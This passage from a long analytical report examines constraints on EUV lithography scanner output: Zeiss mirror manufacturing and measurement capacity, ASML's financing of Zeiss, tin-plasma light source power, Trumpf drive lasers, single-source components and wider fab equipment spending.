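| Reflectivity | After 9 reflections | After 11 reflections | After 13 reflections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 2.1% | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| 68% | 3.1% | 1.4% | 0.7% |
| 70% | 4.0% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| 72% | 5.2% | 2.7% | 1.4% |

Small differences in reflectivity therefore have a large effect. Raising it from 70% to 71% on all 11 surfaces would deliver 17% more light, and contamination that lowered it to 69% would reduce the light by 15%. Less light means longer exposures and fewer wafers an hour. The share of light that actually reaches the wafer is below 2%, because the collector reflects less than the other mirrors, the gas in the scanner absorbs a little light and the dark parts of the mask absorb much more. Makers of light sources usually quote power after the collector, so only the other ten reflections reduce the quoted power, leaving 2.8% of it at 70% reflectivity.

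### Making one mirror

Projection mirrors need extremely accurate surfaces. By a common rule in optics, an image is nearly perfect if the errors in the light wave add up to no more than a fourteenth of the wavelength, which is 0.96 nanometres for EUV. An error in the height of a mirror counts twice, because the light travels to the surface and back. If six mirrors contribute equal and independent errors, each surface may deviate on average by:

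0.96 ÷ (2 × √6) ≈ 0.2 nanometres

Lithography needs mirrors with errors several times smaller than the width of a silicon atom. ZEISS compares the task to measuring a mirror the size of Germany to within 100 micrometres, which is equivalent to roughly 0.1 nanometres on a mirror a metre across.

Each mirror starts as a block of glass or glass-ceramic. The material must barely expand when it warms up, because the finished mirror absorbs about 30% of the light that strikes it and heats up in use. Technicians grind the block close to its final shape, then polish it to finish the shape and remove fine roughness, which scatters light away from the image. A roughness of 0.1 nanometres scatters about 0.9% of EUV light at each mirror, roughly 200 times the share for light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres.

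Polishing tools can't correct errors of less than a nanometre at one spot without disturbing the area around it, so the last corrections use an ion beam. First, an interferometer maps the surface by comparing light reflected from the mirror with a reference wave. A beam of ions then sweeps across the mirror in a vacuum and knocks atoms off it, moving more slowly over the high spots. Technicians measure the mirror again and repeat the correction. If each pass removed 80% of the remaining error, a mirror that started 5 nanometres off would need three passes to get below 0.05 nanometres.

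A machine then coats the mirror in a vacuum, depositing the molybdenum and silicon layer by layer. If every layer pair were 1% too thick, an error of less than 0.1 nanometres, the mirror would reflect best at a wavelength 1% too long. One such mirror would still reflect most of the light, but the light reflects off a series of mirrors, which must all favour the same narrow band of wavelengths. The layers must also vary in thickness across the surface, because light arrives at different angles in different places. The finished stack pulls on the glass and bends it slightly, so the glass must be shaped beforehand to allow for this.

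Finally, technicians fit the mirrors into a frame with sensors and motors, align them with each other and test the projection optics as a unit. This work can begin only when all six mirrors are ready, so one late mirror delays the other five.

### Why more mirrors need more measuring machines

Zeiss takes around a year to make a High-NA mirror. Van Gerven (2026) reports in *Zeiss dismisses bottleneck concerns* that EUV mirrors in general take months to make and that production isn't easy to scale up. Most of the work on a mirror has to happen in sequence, so a second team of technicians would not finish it sooner. Technicians must measure the result of each ion-beam pass before planning the next, and they can't coat the mirror until its shape is right.

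Zeiss can work on many mirrors at once, but each needs time on polishing, coating and measuring machines. Supplying 85 scanners a year, with six projection mirrors each, would take 510 mirrors. If each mirror takes nine months to make, Zeiss would have about 380 in progress at any time. Supplying 110 scanners a year would take 660 mirrors, with 495 in progress.

Measurement could easily become the step that most limits mirror output. Suppose each mirror spends 20 days on a measuring machine that runs 300 days a year. One machine then handles 15 mirrors a year, so Zeiss would need 34 machines for 85 scanners and 44 for 110. If better ion-beam control cut the time to 16 days per mirror, the same 34 machines could handle about 638 mirrors a year, almost enough for 110 scanners. These times are invented, but they show why output could grow much faster than floor space, and why a new building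 might add little without more measuring machines.

ZEISS says the machine that measures High-NA mirrors is the most complex it has ever built. It weighs about 150 tonnes and stands in a vacuum chamber 5 metres across and 10 metres long. Tom's Hardware's *Zeiss expands German site that caps ASML's EUV scanner output* (2026) reports that it has over 100,000 parts, about as many as a low-NA scanner.

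Long production times also fix ASML's output well in advance. If a mirror takes nine months, building and testing the optics takes three, and assembling the scanner takes four, work on the mirrors for a scanner shipping in December 2027 has to begin 16 months earlier, in August 2026. By October 2026, when ASML acknowledged a shortage, it could hardly raise its 2027 output unless Zeiss had a stock of finished mirrors.

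### One supplier and one customer

ASML (2025) says in the notes to its annual accounts that Zeiss SMT is its only supplier of optical columns, which are the complete optics of a scanner, and that ASML is Zeiss SMT's only customer for them. Zeiss SMT can make these columns "only in limited numbers" and only using its facilities in Oberkochen and Wetzlar, Germany. It also makes the lenses for ASML's immersion scanners.

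ASML states in the risk section of the same annual report, its *Strategic report*, that Zeiss SMT's production capacity limits the number of lithography systems it can make. It adds that if Zeiss SMT stopped deliveries for a prolonged period, ASML "would effectively cease to be able to conduct our business". The statement about capacity is not strong evidence of a current shortage, because companies use this section to warn investors of anything that could hurt them. ASML has printed similar warnings for many years, including years when customers wanted fewer scanners than it could build.

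ASML owns 24.9% of Zeiss SMT's holding company through a 2016 deal. Zeiss, which is owned by a charitable foundation, holds the rest. ASML and Zeiss call their arrangement "two companies, one business". Both must approve certain investments, and the price ASML pays for optics varies with both companies' financial performance.

ASML also lends Zeiss SMT money for its factories. In 2021 it agreed to lend up to €1 billion, and in 2024 up to another €1 billion. At the end of 2025, Zeiss SMT owed €839 million under the first agreement and had drawn €610 million under the second. Tom's Hardware reports two more loans from 2025, of €444 million and €212.5 million. It puts the total loans on ASML's books at €1.91 billion, plus €1.19 billion in advance payments for optics. The loans and advance payments together equal about 70% of what ASML paid Zeiss SMT for its products in 2025.

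The terms of ASML's loans make expansion less risky for Zeiss. Under the earlier agreements, Zeiss paid at most 1% interest. Since a revision in May 2025, new loans for factories have been interest-free, with repayment expected over 7 or 15 years. Repayments start after three years and vary with Zeiss SMT's revenue, so they shrink if demand for scanners falls. ASML carries much of the risk that a boom ends before a new factory opens, which usually makes suppliers hesitate to build. A lack of money is therefore unlikely to limit mirror production.

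ASML's spending on optics is a poor guide to how many sets Zeiss makes. Tom's Hardware reports that this spending rose 32%, from €3.33 billion in 2023 to €4.41 billion in 2025. Meanwhile, the number of lithography systems ASML sold fell from 449 to 327. More expensive optics, including those for High-NA, probably explain much of the difference, along with price changes and parts for scanners that ASML had not yet sold.

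### How many people Zeiss SMT employs

Zeiss SMT has more than 7,500 employees, according to ZEISS. A figure of under 1,000 also circulates, but it can't be right for the whole division, because its revenue of €5.06 billion in the year to September 2025 would then be more than €5 million per employee. With 7,500 employees, revenue per employee is about €670,000.

How fast Zeiss can grow depends partly on the size of its workforce. Zeiss SMT has already hired thousands of people, whereas a small workshop with a few hundred irreplaceable experts might struggle to train enough newcomers. ZEISS's *More space, more jobs*, an undated article on its building projects, states that the number of employees tripled in seven years, or grew by about 17% a year. Two more years at this rate would increase the workforce by 37%, while ASML wants to raise low-NA output by 69% between 2026 and 2028 (110 ÷ 65).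 Zeiss would have to raise output per employee by almost a quarter or move people from other work. Neither seems impossible for a product Zeiss has made for years, but new employees need long training before they help much.

### High-NA optics as a competing load

About 1,500 of Zeiss SMT's employees, a fifth of the total, work on High-NA, although ASML had recognised revenue on only six High-NA scanners by the end of 2025. Many of these employees are probably developing the technology rather than making mirrors, so the share should fall as it matures. Even so, each set of High-NA optics will take far more work than a low-NA set. The High-NA projection optics contain more than 40,000 parts and weigh around 12 tonnes, seven times as much as those in a low-NA scanner. The illuminator weighs another 6 tonnes. A High-NA mirror is about twice as large as a low-NA mirror and ten times as heavy.

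Slow adoption of High-NA may have left Zeiss with capacity to make more low-NA optics, to the extent that the same people and machines can make both. The largest measuring chambers are probably of little use for low-NA optics, since Zeiss built them for High-NA mirrors. No public figure shows how many low-NA sets Zeiss could make with the capacity that one High-NA set requires. If the ratio were three to one, optics for the 20 High-NA scanners a year in ASML's 2022 plan would take as much capacity as optics for 60 low-NA scanners, while optics for five High-NA scanners would take only as much as those for 15 low-NA scanners.

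This relief may not last, because larger High-NA shipments are due to start in 2028, when low-NA output reaches 110 or more scanners. Optics for both would have to go through Oberkochen during 2027 and 2028. On the July call transcribed by Benzinga, Fouquet said that ASML was not sacrificing High-NA supply to make more of its other machines. If optics ran short, ASML and Zeiss would have to choose between the two. Making more low-NA scanners would not always be the better choice, because on some layers one High-NA exposure replaces three low-NA ones.

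### New buildings in Oberkochen and Wetzlar

Zeiss SMT broke ground on its largest expansion in Oberkochen in May 2022. ZEISS (2026) announced in July that the site would gain around 25,000 square metres for production and related work, and that employees had moved into the first new building, which contains offices. The other buildings will open in stages, but Zeiss has given no dates. The mirror halls therefore take at least four years from groundbreaking to first use, unless some of them were already in use by July.

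The expansion also predates the current boom. Zeiss started it six months before ASML announced its plan for 90 low-NA and 20 High-NA scanners a year, so it probably sized the buildings for roughly that output. The buildings could still support 110 low-NA scanners a year if High-NA volumes stay low or production becomes more efficient, but Zeiss did not design them for demand above 110.

Buildings for optics take longer to build than ordinary factories because vibration ruins the measurements. They need heavy structures, and their cleanrooms need large ventilation systems that must not shake the floor. Zeiss was also running six building projects at once at Oberkochen, next to halls where it was making optics. Earthworks and demolition can disturb the measuring machines in those halls, so a careless attempt to build faster could reduce current output. Zeiss says it uses many prefabricated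 parts to shorten the work on site.

Zeiss's new plant in Wetzlar should help ASML make more immersion scanners, but it will not add EUV mirrors unless Zeiss changes its purpose. Wetzlar specialises in DUV optics, and Zeiss intended the plant for products such as DUV illuminators. When construction began in March 2023, Zeiss planned a plant of more than 12,000 square metres with about 150 new jobs, to be completed in 2025 (ZEISS, 2023). It was still under construction in July 2026.

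### Zeiss's answer to the bottleneck worry

Zeiss has been a bottleneck at least twice. Van Gerven recalls that chipmakers ordered more EUV scanners than Zeiss's capacity allowed in the late 2010s, when the technology became ready for volume production, and again during the pandemic chip boom. When ASML announced its 30% increases in July 2026, the obvious worry was that Zeiss would become a bottleneck again.

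Frank Rohmund, who heads Zeiss SMT, told Bloomberg in an August interview that he was confident Zeiss could meet the high demand, according to Nieuws.nl's *Zeiss kan vraag aan* (2026). The company pointed to the expansion in Oberkochen and the factory at another site, and said it could expand further if necessary. If the other site is Wetzlar, that factory is mainly for DUV. The reports of the interview give no number of mirror sets and no date, so it is unclear whether "demand" meant 85 scanners a year, 110, or more.

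Fouquet's statement in October is stronger evidence, because he admitted the shortage and could have blamed a supplier, but said that ASML's supply chain, including Zeiss, was not the limiting factor. KSL reports that ASML was then considering perhaps a dozen scanners beyond the 110 for 2028, which would require about 122 sets of low-NA optics in total. JPMorgan's analysts had already concluded in September that the supply chain was not the limiting factor, but they got their information from ASML. ASML and Zeiss both benefit from reassuring customers, and there is no independent count of mirror output to check their claims against.

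Zeiss can probably supply about 110 low-NA sets in 2028. Supplying 122 is plausible but less certain, because High-NA orders are due to rise at the same time. If Rohmund's offer to expand further means new buildings, it would add supply only in later years. If Zeiss began a hall in 2027 and it took as long to build as the first building at Oberkochen, it would open in 2031, and its first mirrors would reach working scanners a year or two later. Before then, additional optics would have to come from faster work on each mirror, more machines in the halls Zeiss already has or is building, and capacity that High-NA doesn't use.

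## Light sources, lasers, stages and other components

Besides a set of mirrors from Zeiss, each scanner needs a light source, a laser to drive that source, and stages that carry the mask and the wafer. Brighter light sources increase capacity without more machines because they raise the output of each scanner.

### From tin droplets to EUV light

EUV scanners get their light from a plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have lost some of their electrons. ASML uses tin because tin atoms that have lost about 8 to 14 electrons all radiate strongly near 13.5 nanometres.

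Inside a vacuum vessel, a nozzle fires droplets of molten tin about 30 micrometres across, less than half the width of a human hair. Older machines fire 50,000 droplets a second and the newest fire 60,000, according to *Trumpf and the Laser Inside Every EUV Machine* (Frontier | Winston, 2026). A laser hits each droplet twice. A weak pre-pulse flattens the droplet into a disc, which absorbs the next pulse better than a sphere would. A few microseconds later, the much stronger main pulse heats the tin to about 220,000 degrees Celsius and turns it into plasma. The source could not reach industrial power levels without the pre-pulse, according to *Characterization of angularly resolved EUV emission from 2-μm-wavelength laser-driven Sn plasmas* (2021).

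The plasma emits light in every direction, and a bowl-shaped collector mirror made by Zeiss focuses part of it through a small opening into the scanner. Tin could quickly ruin this mirror. Light crosses any film on the mirror twice, so a layer of tin one nanometre thick absorbs about an eighth of it, and the source uses roughly 0.4 kilograms of tin a day at 50,000 droplets a second. Hydrogen flowing through the vessel slows the tin ions and carries tin away from the mirror. Reactive hydrogen atoms turn tin that still lands on the mirror into a gas, which pumps remove. The collector still loses reflectivity over time, and the fab has to stop the scanner to replace it.

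The EUV source in a current low-NA scanner sends about 500 watts of EUV light into the optics. That is 1.25% of the 40 kilowatts that the laser delivers to the tin, and 0.05% of the source's electricity use of about a megawatt.

### Source power from 10 to 600 watts

Weak light sources delayed EUV lithography by almost a decade. ASML had planned to bring it into production around 2010, but in 2011 its technology chief admitted that the source was "obviously not a great story" (van Gerven, 2025, *ASML's road to 1000-watt EUV source power*). A rival source from Xtreme had reached 30 watts by then, but chipmakers needed about 100 watts to expose 60 wafers an hour (EE Journal, 2012).

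| Year | EUV power (W) | Wafers per hour | Dose (mJ/cm²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2014 | about 10 | 9 | – |
| 2018 | 250 | 125 | 20 |
| 2019 | about 250 | 170 | 20 |
| 2024 | over 500 | 220, after an upgrade | 30 |
| Target for 2031 | 1,000 | 330 | – |

The 250-watt source made EUV practical. An output of 125 wafers an hour required more than 205 watts, according to *Extreme UV Keeps Pace with Moores Law*, and in 2018 Samsung and TSMC found the productivity good enough for production. The next model, the NXE:3400C, reached 170 wafers an hour with little extra power, probably because its optics lost less light and it handled wafers faster. A later increase to over 500 watts allowed the NXE:3800E to process 60 more wafers an hour than its predecessor, according to ASML's conference abstract *High-power EUV light sources (>500w) for high throughput* (2024). The 2024 figure assumes a 50% higher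 dose than the 2019 one, so the table understates the improvement.

A stronger laser explains only part of these gains. Laser power rose by a third, from 30 kilowatts in 2018 to 40 now, while EUV power doubled, so the source produces about 1.5 times as much EUV light per unit of laser power. One problem was that light bounced off the plasma back into the laser, where amplifying it wasted energy meant for the next pulse. Winston reports that a module to block these reflections roughly doubled the EUV light from each shot.

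### The 1,000-watt demonstration

In February 2026 ASML announced that a test source in San Diego had produced 1,000 watts of EUV light. ASML's most powerful industrial source, used on High-NA scanners, produces 600 watts (van Gerven, 2026, *ASML hits 1,000 W in EUV source proof of concept*). The new source fires 100,000 tin droplets a second and hits each with three laser pulses. The first pre-pulse flattens the droplet, the second thins out the tin, and the main pulse turns it into plasma.

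The increase in EUV source power from 250 to 600 watts came mostly from getting more light out of each droplet, and the increase to 1,000 watts comes from using more droplets. The 250-watt source of 2018 got about 5 millijoules of EUV light from each droplet (250 watts ÷ 50,000 droplets per second). The 600-watt source gets 10 millijoules per droplet at 60,000 droplets per second, and the 1,000-watt source gets the same amount per droplet at 100,000 per second.

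With more droplets, the vessel must handle about 0.8 kilograms of tin a day if the droplets stay the same size. The droplets are also only 10 microseconds apart, so the plasma from one can more easily push the next off course. If the 600-watt source uses the laser's full 40 kilowatts, the 1,000-watt source would need about 67 kilowatts at the same efficiency. Better shaping of the tin should reduce that figure.

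In *Exclusive-ASML unveils EUV light source advance that could yield 50% more chips*, a Reuters story posted by Nenni, Michael Purvis, who leads ASML's work on the source, said it ran "under all the same requirements that you could see at a customer". He saw a fairly clear path to 1,500 watts and no fundamental obstacle to 2,000. This is good evidence that the physics works, though an ASML spokesperson told Heise's *EUV Lithography* that the test was a research milestone, not yet a commercial one. LaForge, Rajyaguru and colleagues (2018) were already describing research towards 500 watts, and ASML first shipped a low-NA scanner with that much power in 2024. A similar gap would put a 1,000-watt scanner in fabs in 2031 or 2032.

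In February ASML spoke of 330 wafers an hour by 2030, but in April it moved the date to 2031. The roadmap in Tom's Hardware's *ASML makes breakthrough in EUV chipmaking tech* lists intermediate low-NA models with more than 250 wafers an hour in 2027 and more than 280 in 2029. The 2027 model is probably the one ASML now calls the NXE:3800F and specifies at 260.

The specified speed of new scanners would grow 7.5% a year if it went from 230 wafers an hour in 2026 to 330 in 2031. The speed of the whole fleet will depend partly on upgrades. ASML could not tell Heise whether owners of existing scanners will be able to install the 1,000-watt source. If they cannot, the source will add little to chip output before 2032.

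### Stages, mirrors, resist and mask protection

To reach 330 wafers an hour, today's scanners would need both more power and less time spent on loading, alignment and movement. In the earlier example of an NXE:3800E that spends half its time on exposure, doubling the power would save 3.9 seconds per wafer and raise throughput from 230 to 307 wafers an hour. Reaching 330 would require saving another 0.8 seconds per wafer on the other steps.

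The stages also have to move faster during exposure. ASML's standard throughput test, described in slides published by EUV Litho, exposes 96 rectangles on a wafer. If exposing all of them takes 7.8 seconds, the image sweeps across the wafer at about 0.4 metres a second. The mask moves four times as fast, at 1.6 metres a second, because the optics shrink the image fourfold. Doubling the power at the same dose would raise the mask's speed to 3.2 metres a second, and its stage would have to reverse direction after each sweep without shaking the rest of the machine.

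High-NA scanners need more of these sweeps because their optics cover only half the usual area at a time. Larger masks would remove this limit and could raise High-NA productivity by 40%, ASML's technology chief told Nellis of Reuters. ASML aims to have the larger masks ready for volume production by 2033.

Mirrors also heat up more under a stronger source. A mirror that reflects 70% of 1,000 watts absorbs 300 watts, twice as much as it would from a 500-watt source. The heat slightly changes the mirror's shape, so the scanner needs better cooling and correction to keep the image sharp. Tom's Hardware reports that ASML has designed new projection optics that lose less light and should eventually support more than 450 wafers an hour.

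The mask needs protection from dust and heat. Chipmakers can cover it with a pellicle, a very thin membrane that keeps particles out of focus so they don't print on every chip. Light crosses the pellicle on its way to the mask and again on its way back, so the scanner loses 19% of its light if the membrane lets through 90% each time. The membrane also absorbs twice as much heat when source power doubles. A fab can leave the pellicle off, but one particle on the mask could then spoil many wafers before anyone notices.

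Resist makers could help by developing resists that need less light, but random variation in where photons land makes this hard for fine patterns. Fabs may instead use the extra power for higher doses. At 60 millijoules per square centimetre, the NXE:3800E in the example processed only 153 wafers an hour. Doubling the source power would bring it back to 230, a gain of 50%, compared with 33% at the lower dose. A stronger source therefore helps most on the layers that now take longest to expose, even if the scanner never reaches 330 wafers an hour on them.

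### Trumpf's drive laser

Trumpf, a family-owned German company in Ditzingen, near Stuttgart, makes the drive laser for every EUV scanner. The laser sends pulses of a few watts through a chain of amplifiers filled with carbon dioxide. It usually stands one floor below the scanner, and the beam travels through up to 30 metres of pipe to reach the tin. The laser has about 450,000 parts, so the usual count of 100,000 parts for a scanner evidently excludes it.

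Trumpf has been the only supplier of these carbon dioxide lasers since 2005, and TRUMPF (2025) calls its partnership with ASML exclusive. Mitsubishi Electric once built amplifiers for a competing EUV source, so another company could probably learn to make such a laser, but ASML would need years to qualify it. Researchers are studying 2-micrometre solid-state lasers that might replace carbon dioxide lasers, but these have not yet reached the power a scanner needs.

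Assembling a laser takes about ten weeks. By the same calculation as for scanners, Trumpf needs room to assemble about 13 lasers at a time to deliver 65 a year, 16 for 85 a year and 21 for 110. Trumpf can add floor space more easily than Zeiss can. In 2015 it planned a 34,000-square-metre EUV building that would cost €70 million and take two years to build, according to *Trumpf Plans €70M EUV Facility in Ditzingen* (2015). Even a building begun in early 2027 could therefore add capacity before the end of the decade.

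Trumpf also seems able to find the workers. TRUMPF (2026) reports 16,960 employees in June 2026, about 5,350 of them in Ditzingen. The total was about 19,000 two years earlier, before weak demand for its other machines led to cuts. EUV sales grew noticeably over the year to June 2026, so the company could move some experienced staff to lasers. These figures don't include a separate headcount for EUV, and the latest one Winston cites is about 350 for 2017.

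A redesigned laser, which Trumpf put into series production in 2026, complicates the expansion. It weighs more than 20 tonnes, while the current one weighs over 10. It should be more reliable and use less energy, but early units may take longer to build, just as ASML wants many more of them. If assembly took 15 weeks instead of ten, building 110 lasers a year would require 32 assembly places.

### Cymer and the other suppliers

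Cymer, ASML's light-source subsidiary in San Diego, makes the droplet generator and other key parts of the EUV source. It also makes the lasers that supply light to immersion scanners, though chipmakers can get these from the Japanese company Gigaphoton instead. Gigaphoton has also built a tin-plasma EUV source, but for mask-inspection machines, which need far less power than scanners. Ueda, Iwamoto and colleagues (2024) ran this source for 1,500 hours with 99% availability. Gigaphoton thus has useful experience with droplets and debris, but that does not make it a second supplier of EUV sources for scanners.

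| Component | Maker and place | Second source |
|---|---|---|
| EUV light source | Cymer (ASML), San Diego | None for scanners |
| Drive laser | Trumpf, Ditzingen | None |
| Diamond windows for the laser | II-VI (now Coherent), United States | Other makers of optical diamond, after qualification |
| Collector mirror | Zeiss, Germany | None in volume production |
| Mask stage, also called the reticle stage | ASML, Wilton, Connecticut (sometimes misreported as Wilmington) | None |
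| Wafer clamps and tables | ASML, Berlin | Few, if any |
| Wafer handlers, frames and vacuum parts | VDL in Eindhoven, and other precision engineering firms | Possible for many parts |

Production of the parts in the last row is probably the easiest to expand. VDL, a Dutch industrial group, builds mechanical modules for ASML, and other firms with precise machine tools could learn to make many of the same parts. Those firms would need to meet strict cleanliness rules, because a trace of oil or the wrong metal inside a vacuum chamber can contaminate the mirrors.

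Some of ASML's suppliers depend on specialist suppliers of their own. The laser beam passes through synthetic diamond windows in Trumpf's amplifiers, because diamond absorbs very little of the light and conducts heat away quickly. Winston reports that II-VI expanded its production of these windows for Trumpf in 2018. A forecast that covers only ASML's direct suppliers would miss a shortage of these windows until Trumpf's deliveries slowed.

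### How one missing part stops a scanner

A scanner needs every component, so the scarcest one sets the output:

scanners per year = the smallest of (supply of each component ÷ number needed per scanner)

If ASML had mirrors and lasers for 110 scanners but wafer clamps for only 100, it could finish only 100. Even rare delays add up across many parts. If a scanner had 500 single-source parts, each with a 99.9% chance of arriving on time, all 500 would arrive on time for only 61% of scanners (0.999⁵⁰⁰).

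Stockpiles protect well against shortages of small parts. For a part that costs €50,000, a three-month supply at 110 scanners a year costs about €1.4 million, which is trivial compared with the cost of delaying a single €250 million scanner. Stockpiles of lasers and mirrors cost far more. Stockpiles also don't help for long if the part's maker has too little capacity.

A fire at ASML's Berlin plant tested these defences in January 2022. The plant, which ASML acquired when it bought Berliner Glas in 2020, makes the clamps that hold wafers in EUV scanners. The clamps use electrostatic force because suction does not work in a vacuum. The fire damaged only about 200 of the site's 32,000 square metres, but that was enough to disrupt production of the clamps. Within about two weeks, ASML said it could manage the damage without a significant effect on that year's output.

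Wider shortages did more harm later that year. In July 2022 ASML said that late parts were delaying the start of scanner assembly. It made up some of the time by shipping more machines before their final tests, and expected this to push about €2.8 billion of revenue into 2023, up from an earlier estimate of €1 billion. It also cut its forecast of 2022 sales growth from 20% to about 10%. Most of that cut came from recording revenue later for machines that customers had already received, so the loss of output was smaller than the cut suggests.

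Scanners already in fabs need some of the same parts as new ones. Collectors and droplet generators wear out, so demand for them depends mainly on the installed base. If each of the roughly 372 low-NA scanners sold by the end of 2026 needed one new collector a year, replacements would use nearly six times as many collectors as that year's 65 new machines. A shortage of these parts could lower the availability of the whole fleet even while shipments of new scanners rose on schedule.

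## Deposition, etch, inspection and other fab equipment

A new scanner adds no wafer capacity until the fab has the rest of its machines. A large leading-edge fab needs well over a thousand of these other machines to deposit and etch films, clean wafers and check the results. Together with scanners, they are called wafer fabrication equipment. Lam Research, an American maker of deposition and etch machines, estimates spending on this equipment in the mid-$150 billion range for 2026 and above $200 billion for 2027 (Lam Research, *Q1 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026).

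### What the machines do and who makes them

Deposition machines add material to the wafer in several ways. In chemical vapour deposition, gases react on the hot wafer and leave a solid film. Physical vapour deposition knocks atoms off a block of metal so that they land on the wafer. Epitaxy grows new crystal that continues the crystal below it, and electroplating fills trenches and holes with copper.

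Atomic layer deposition is slower and more precise. One gas sticks to the surface until it has filled every free spot, pumps remove the excess, and a second gas reacts with the molecules that stuck. Each cycle adds about 0.1 nanometres, so a 2-nanometre film takes about 20 cycles. The film has the same thickness everywhere, even inside deep holes and on the undersides of structures, where other methods leave gaps.

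Most etch machines use a plasma. An electric field drives the plasma's ions straight down, which keeps the walls of a hole vertical. For other steps, chipmakers use gases that remove one material but barely affect the material next to it.

Coater/developers, or tracks, coat wafers with resist before exposure and develop it afterward. A track usually passes wafers directly to an adjacent scanner, so a fab needs about one track per scanner. Tokyo Electron of Japan makes about 90% of tracks, and nearly all of those linked to EUV scanners.

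Inspection machines look for defects, and metrology machines measure film thickness, line width and overlay. They don't change the wafer, but engineers need them to find out why chips fail. KLA, an American company, leads both markets. ASML also sells some, mainly for measuring overlay and finding small defects with electron beams.

The shares below are approximate figures for the mid-2020s, and they depend on where analysts draw the line between one class and another.

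| Machine class | Leading supplier and share | Other suppliers | Near-monopoly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Etch | Lam Research, over 40% | Tokyo Electron, Applied Materials | No |
| Chemical vapour deposition | Applied Materials, about 30% | Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | No |
| Physical vapour deposition | Applied Materials, about 80% | Ulvac and others | Yes |
| Atomic layer deposition, one wafer at a time | ASM International, over 50% | Tokyo Electron, Lam Research | No |
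| Resist coating and developing | Tokyo Electron, about 90% | SCREEN | Yes |
| Inspection and metrology | KLA, over 50% | Applied Materials, Hitachi High-Tech, ASML | On some steps |
| EUV mask inspection with EUV light | Lasertec, about 100% | None | Yes |
| Multi-beam mask writers | IMS Nanofabrication, about 90% | NuFlare | Yes |

### Mask writers and mask inspection

The last two classes in the table serve the shops that make masks. A mask writer draws the pattern on the mask with electrons. Older writers use a single beam, which takes far too long on the most complex EUV masks. Machines from IMS, an Austrian company that Intel controls, use about 262,000 beams at once and take roughly ten hours per mask.

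The Japanese company Lasertec makes the only machine that inspects patterned EUV masks with EUV light. A flaw buried in a mask's reflective layers can be invisible at longer wavelengths and still print on every chip. EUV light also passes through the pellicle, a mask's protective cover, so a mask shop can inspect the mask with the pellicle on.

A shortage of mask writers or mask inspection machines would have a different effect from a shortage of etchers, because demand for masks depends more on the number of chip designs than on the number of wafers. A writer that takes ten hours per mask and runs 80% of the time makes about 700 masks a year, enough for 35 designs with 20 EUV masks each. If mask shops ran short of writers, new chips would be delayed, but fabs could keep printing existing designs with the masks they have. For inspection, mask shops can fall back on KLA's machines, which use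 longer wavelengths or electrons, or they can print a test wafer and search it for repeated defects. Chipmakers relied largely on such methods when they began EUV production in 2019.

### The spending split and lithography intensity

Chipmakers don't publish tool lists, but prices and step counts are enough for a rough estimate. The example here is a fab that processes 50,000 wafers a month at the 3-nanometre node and costs $17 billion to equip. It needs 13 EUV scanners if each wafer takes 20 EUV exposures and each scanner, a new NXE:3800E, makes 922,000 useful exposures a year. The other 50 or so exposures per wafer need about 22 DUV scanners if each makes 1.4 million exposures a year. The remaining rows are estimates from typical prices and each equipment class's share of industry sales.

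| Class | Share of spending | Cost ($ billion) | Machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography | 30% | 5.0 | 35 |
| Deposition | 21% | 3.6 | 450 |
| Etch | 18% | 3.1 | 450 |
| Inspection and metrology | 13% | 2.2 | 350 |
| Cleaning | 6% | 1.0 | 200 |
| Ion implantation and heat treatment | 6% | 1.0 | 200 |
| Polishing | 3% | 0.5 | 100 |
| Resist coating and developing | 3% | 0.5 | 35 |

Each of the 13 EUV scanners supports about $1.3 billion of equipment, more than four times its own price. A chipmaker that is one scanner short leaves the rest of that equipment underused, so it has a strong reason to order scanners first.

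The 30% in the first row is this fab's lithography intensity, the share of equipment spending that goes to lithography. For the whole industry, the share is closer to a quarter. ASML sold about €24.5 billion of new systems in 2025, or $28 billion at $1.15 to the euro. That is 26% of the year's equipment spending, which Lam puts at roughly $110 billion, according to MarketBeat's *Lam Research Q2 Earnings Call Highlights*. ASML's October forecast for 2026 implies about €32 billion of system sales, excluding service and upgrades, or 24% of Lam's total for that year. Nikon and Canon add one or two percentage points in both years. EUV scanners account for about half of ASML's system sales, and so for roughly an eighth of all equipment spending.

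Chip types differ widely from the average. Patel and Ahmad (2022), in *Lithography Intensity And Long-Term Wafer Demand*, put the figure at only 10% to 12% for NAND flash, the memory that stores data when the power is off. NAND makers stack hundreds of layers of cells and etch through many of them at once, so one exposure serves a whole stack. They use no EUV, but they compete with logic and DRAM makers for deposition and etch machines.

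### New chip designs need more etch and deposition

Logic makers switched to gate-all-around transistors at the 2-nanometre node. In these transistors, current flows through several thin, stacked sheets of silicon, and the gate that switches it wraps around every sheet. To build them, a fab grows alternating layers of silicon and silicon-germanium by epitaxy, etches away the silicon-germanium without damaging the silicon sheets, and fills the gaps, which are about 10 nanometres high, with an insulator and metals. Atomic layer deposition does most of the filling because it can coat the underside of a sheet.

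In 2025, Lam expected its possible sales per logic wafer to double over several generations. Its chief executive, Tim Archer, told analysts in October 2026 that the industry was perhaps halfway there.

Backside power adds more such steps. Chipmakers usually run power and signals through the same stack of wiring above the transistors. With backside power, they bond the finished front of the wafer to a carrier, grind away nearly all of the original wafer's silicon, and build the power wiring on the back. That takes extra deposition, plating and etching, plus bonding and thinning machines that a conventional fab hardly needs. The wiring on the back is coarse enough to print with DUV scanners.

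Memory production is also coming to rely more on etch and deposition. HBM makers etch deep vertical holes through each chip and fill them with copper to connect the stack. DRAM itself may become three-dimensional. An analyst on the Lam call said a large memory company planned to prioritize 3D DRAM over 4F², the more compact flat cell that would use more EUV layers. Archer replied that moving directly to 3D would raise demand for etch and deposition even sooner than Lam had thought. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but 3D NAND did shift spending toward etch and deposition.

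Lam says the share of equipment spending it can compete for has grown by four percentage points over the past few years. In April it put that share at slightly above the mid-30s percent, according to Machine Herald (2026), an automated news site.

Lithography intensity can fall while the need for scanners rises. If a new node raises lithography spending per wafer by 10% and all other equipment spending by 25%, intensity in the example fab drops from 30% to 27%, even though each wafer needs more scanner time. A falling share therefore doesn't show that EUV has stopped limiting output.

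Yearly shares can also mislead because chipmakers buy different machines at different times. Applied Materials' *Q4 Fiscal 2025 Earnings Call* (2025) describes leading-edge logic spending in 2025 as tilted towards advanced lithography. The company therefore expected orders for other machines to follow in 2026, and they did.

### Equipment spending and its forecasts

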